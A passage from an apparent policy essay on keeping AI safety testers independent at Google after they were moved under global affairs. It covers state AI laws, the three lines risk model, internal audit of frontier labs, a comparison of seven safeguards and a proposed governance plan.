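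The protection would probably cover only some of Google's transferred team. Staff who test for biological weapons seem to qualify. Those who study the psychological effects of chatbots may not, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A chatbot that slowly made thousands of teenagers more isolated wouldn't meet that definition. California's general whistleblower law might still protect a researcher who reported a legal violation. Contractors were dropped from SB 53 before it passed, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature, which matters at companies that use them to test models.

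Enforcement is the law's biggest weakness. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips and suspicion. An edit by a lobbyist would probably come to light only if a reviewer reported it.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* closely follows California's law. It has the same requirement to describe internal governance, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It lacks California's whistleblower protections, according to Morrison Foerster's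 *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York has one advantage. It is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law, and the department will have broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office may also demand further reporting or publication, according to Morrison Foerster. It could use that power to ask developers who sets their testers' pay and who can edit the testers' findings, which the Act doesn't require them to disclose. A federal law could still override both states' laws.

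### The three lines model

The EU code's division of responsibility closely resembles the three lines model, a common way for companies to organise risk management. The first line is the people who build and sell products, and they are responsible for the risks. The second line is specialists, such as risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board.

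The model became popular after the financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew it said their organisation followed it, according to Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. There is a little evidence for internal audit on its own. In a small survey of multinational companies in Germany, managers whose units had been audited perceived a greater fall in risk than other managers did. But an audit could easily make managers feel safer without reducing risk.

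Critics say that the second line is often too close to people chasing profits and lacks the skills to challenge them. It may also not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it, a problem similar to the Google testers' worry about losing sight of Gemini's development. Critics also say that several layers of checking create a false sense of security, because each group assumes another will catch the problem.

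Schuett suggested that in an AI company using the model, the executives in charge of research or products would be responsible for the risks. A chief risk officer would lead the second line and report to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Big technology companies already have internal auditors and could assign some of them to AI, while a smaller lab would have to appoint at least one. Outside directors need the auditors' help because they work part-time and otherwise depend on what the executives tell them.

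Schuett thought companies should generally avoid giving the second line's duties to ethics, policy or technical safety teams, because those teams rarely see risk management as their job. That reason is less convincing for Google's testers, who clearly assess risks. Still, Schuett preferred a risk or compliance department, which is closer to what Google did with Responsible Innovation in 2022 than to its 2026 transfer.

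Lobbyists don't clearly fit the model because they neither build the product nor check it. An auditor who asked only whether the testers were independent of Gemini's developers could approve the new arrangement without noticing the lobbying. The auditor would also need to ask what the testers' boss has told governments and whether any of the testers' findings contradict it.

### What internal audit could check

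Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett also accepted that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can win auditors over, and that much depends on how good individual auditors are.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model, the systems around it (such as access controls) and the company's governance. A model audit is expensive, can delay a release and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways to trick the model. A governance audit, which examines who makes decisions and how staff can raise concerns, costs less, causes little delay and stays useful for longer.

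A governance audit is also the kind of audit that could catch interference by lobbyists. The auditors would mostly need internal reports, test records and interviews with staff, so the company wouldn't have to give them the model's code or weights. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies' outside checks cover governance. Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test what models can do but don't check who edited a company's findings.

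Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases at once, and some of its criticisms would arrive many months late. The company could audit more often or allow a quick review after a dispute. It could also have an in-house head of audit work with outside specialists, which keeps the most sensitive material inside the company and makes the result more credible.

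### Seven safeguards compared

The table uses the threat categories from the accountants' code. Here, self-interest means a reviewer's worry about pay or promotion, and intimidation means pressure from managers.

| Safeguard | Threat it mainly reduces | Main cost | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate executives for review and lobbying | Advocacy threat from the reviewers' boss | Slower contact between reviewers and policy staff | The chief executive may also lobby |
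| Right to go to the board | Intimidation | Directors' time | Reviewers may be afraid to use it |
| Protected pay and dismissal | Self-interest and intimidation | Harder to replace a poor reviewer | The company can still cut the budget for tests |
| Right to publish | Intimidation over unwelcome findings | Legal and security risks | No help if the study never starts |
| Recusal from lobbying | Advocacy threat | Less expert help for policy staff | Informal pressure leaves no record |
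| Internal audit | Self-review threat, in part | Staff time and some delay | Auditors have the same employer |
| Outside evaluators | Self-review threat | Fees, and the risk of sharing secret models | The company usually chooses them |

No single safeguard covers all the threats. Putting ethics review and lobbying under separate executives doesn't reduce the self-review threat. Outside evaluators reduce that threat the most, but they can't protect an employee whose boss is unhappy with a finding.

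Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, can mean that reviewers stay out of lobbying or that an executive who lobbies stays out of decisions about findings. The second matters more when reviewers and lobbyists share a boss, because that boss could still change a test report if only the reviewers were recused.

Outside evaluators are weakest when the company can easily replace them. FTI Consulting, the first DSA auditor of the social network X, was unusually critical, including on matters that the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different firm, BDO, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Companies also change auditors for ordinary reasons such as price, but other evaluators will have noticed what happened to FTI. Companies could reduce this problem by having a board committee hire evaluators for a fixed term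 and requiring it to explain any early dismissal. Anthropic's Trust has the power to approve outside reviewers, which is a step in that direction.

### A 90-person testing team inside global affairs

Google could use six of the seven safeguards without moving its testers again. The seventh, separate executives, would require another transfer, but Google could get part of the benefit by taking some powers away from the head of global affairs. The following plan is one way to do this and assumes that Google hasn't already made similar arrangements.

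A committee of Alphabet's board would approve the team leader's pay and the yearly testing budget. Google would need the committee's agreement to dismiss the leader or make a large cut to the team. Directors could also approve a rule that bonuses depend on the quality of the testing and not on product launches or legislation, since they couldn't sensibly set the pay of all 90 people.

The head of global affairs would still handle ordinary management, such as office space and hiring procedures, but would take no part in test plans, risk ratings or decisions to publish. Lawyers could make written corrections to legal terms. Someone without launch targets or lobbying duties would settle disputes. The head of compliance would be a natural choice, provided that person doesn't also report to global affairs. Google hasn't made clear whether that is the case.

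Google would also keep a log of every proposed test, the first and final ratings, and the reason for any change. Internal auditors could then examine the changes directly. If each check took two hours, one auditor could review the 81 withdrawn warnings in the earlier invented example in about four weeks.

Suppose that two weeks before a vote on a testing law, the testers find that an unreleased Gemini model gives useful help with a dangerous virus. They record a high rating and send it to DeepMind's launch forum and to global affairs on the same day. A lobbyist objects that the test was unrealistic. The testers can repeat it, and if the result changes, they record why. If the lobbyist still wants a lower rating without new evidence, the team's leader can go straight to the board committee. The company can still release the model or oppose the law, but it can't base either decision on a quietly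 edited report.

The chatbot studies need different protection, since their results may never go to a launch forum and California's law may not protect the researchers. The board committee could receive a list of the studies that managers refused to let researchers start, with the managers' reasons. Google could also let researchers publish within, say, 90 days of finishing a study, after removing private data and anything dangerous, so that managers couldn't delay an unwelcome paper indefinitely.

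None of this would restore the testers' access to Gemini's developers. Google would need a separate rule about how early the testers receive each model and which planning meetings they attend. It could also have some testers work alongside the developers while remaining in global affairs, which may be the easiest change of all.

The plan relies heavily on directors taking an interest. US banks that had to create risk committees did not become measurably safer, and a committee at Alphabet could approve whatever the executives proposed. Informal pressure would also remain, because testers would still see the head of global affairs at meetings and know what results that person hoped for. Google could make the rules for weapons tests harder to ignore by adding them to the safety framework it publishes under California law.

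If Google adopted only two of these measures, the best choices would probably be board control of the leader's pay and a log that internal auditors check. Together they would make it harder to punish an unwelcome finding and easier to notice a missing one. If the head of global affairs kept control of pay, budgets and ratings, the other safeguards would be much weaker, and moving the team to another executive would be worth the disruption.
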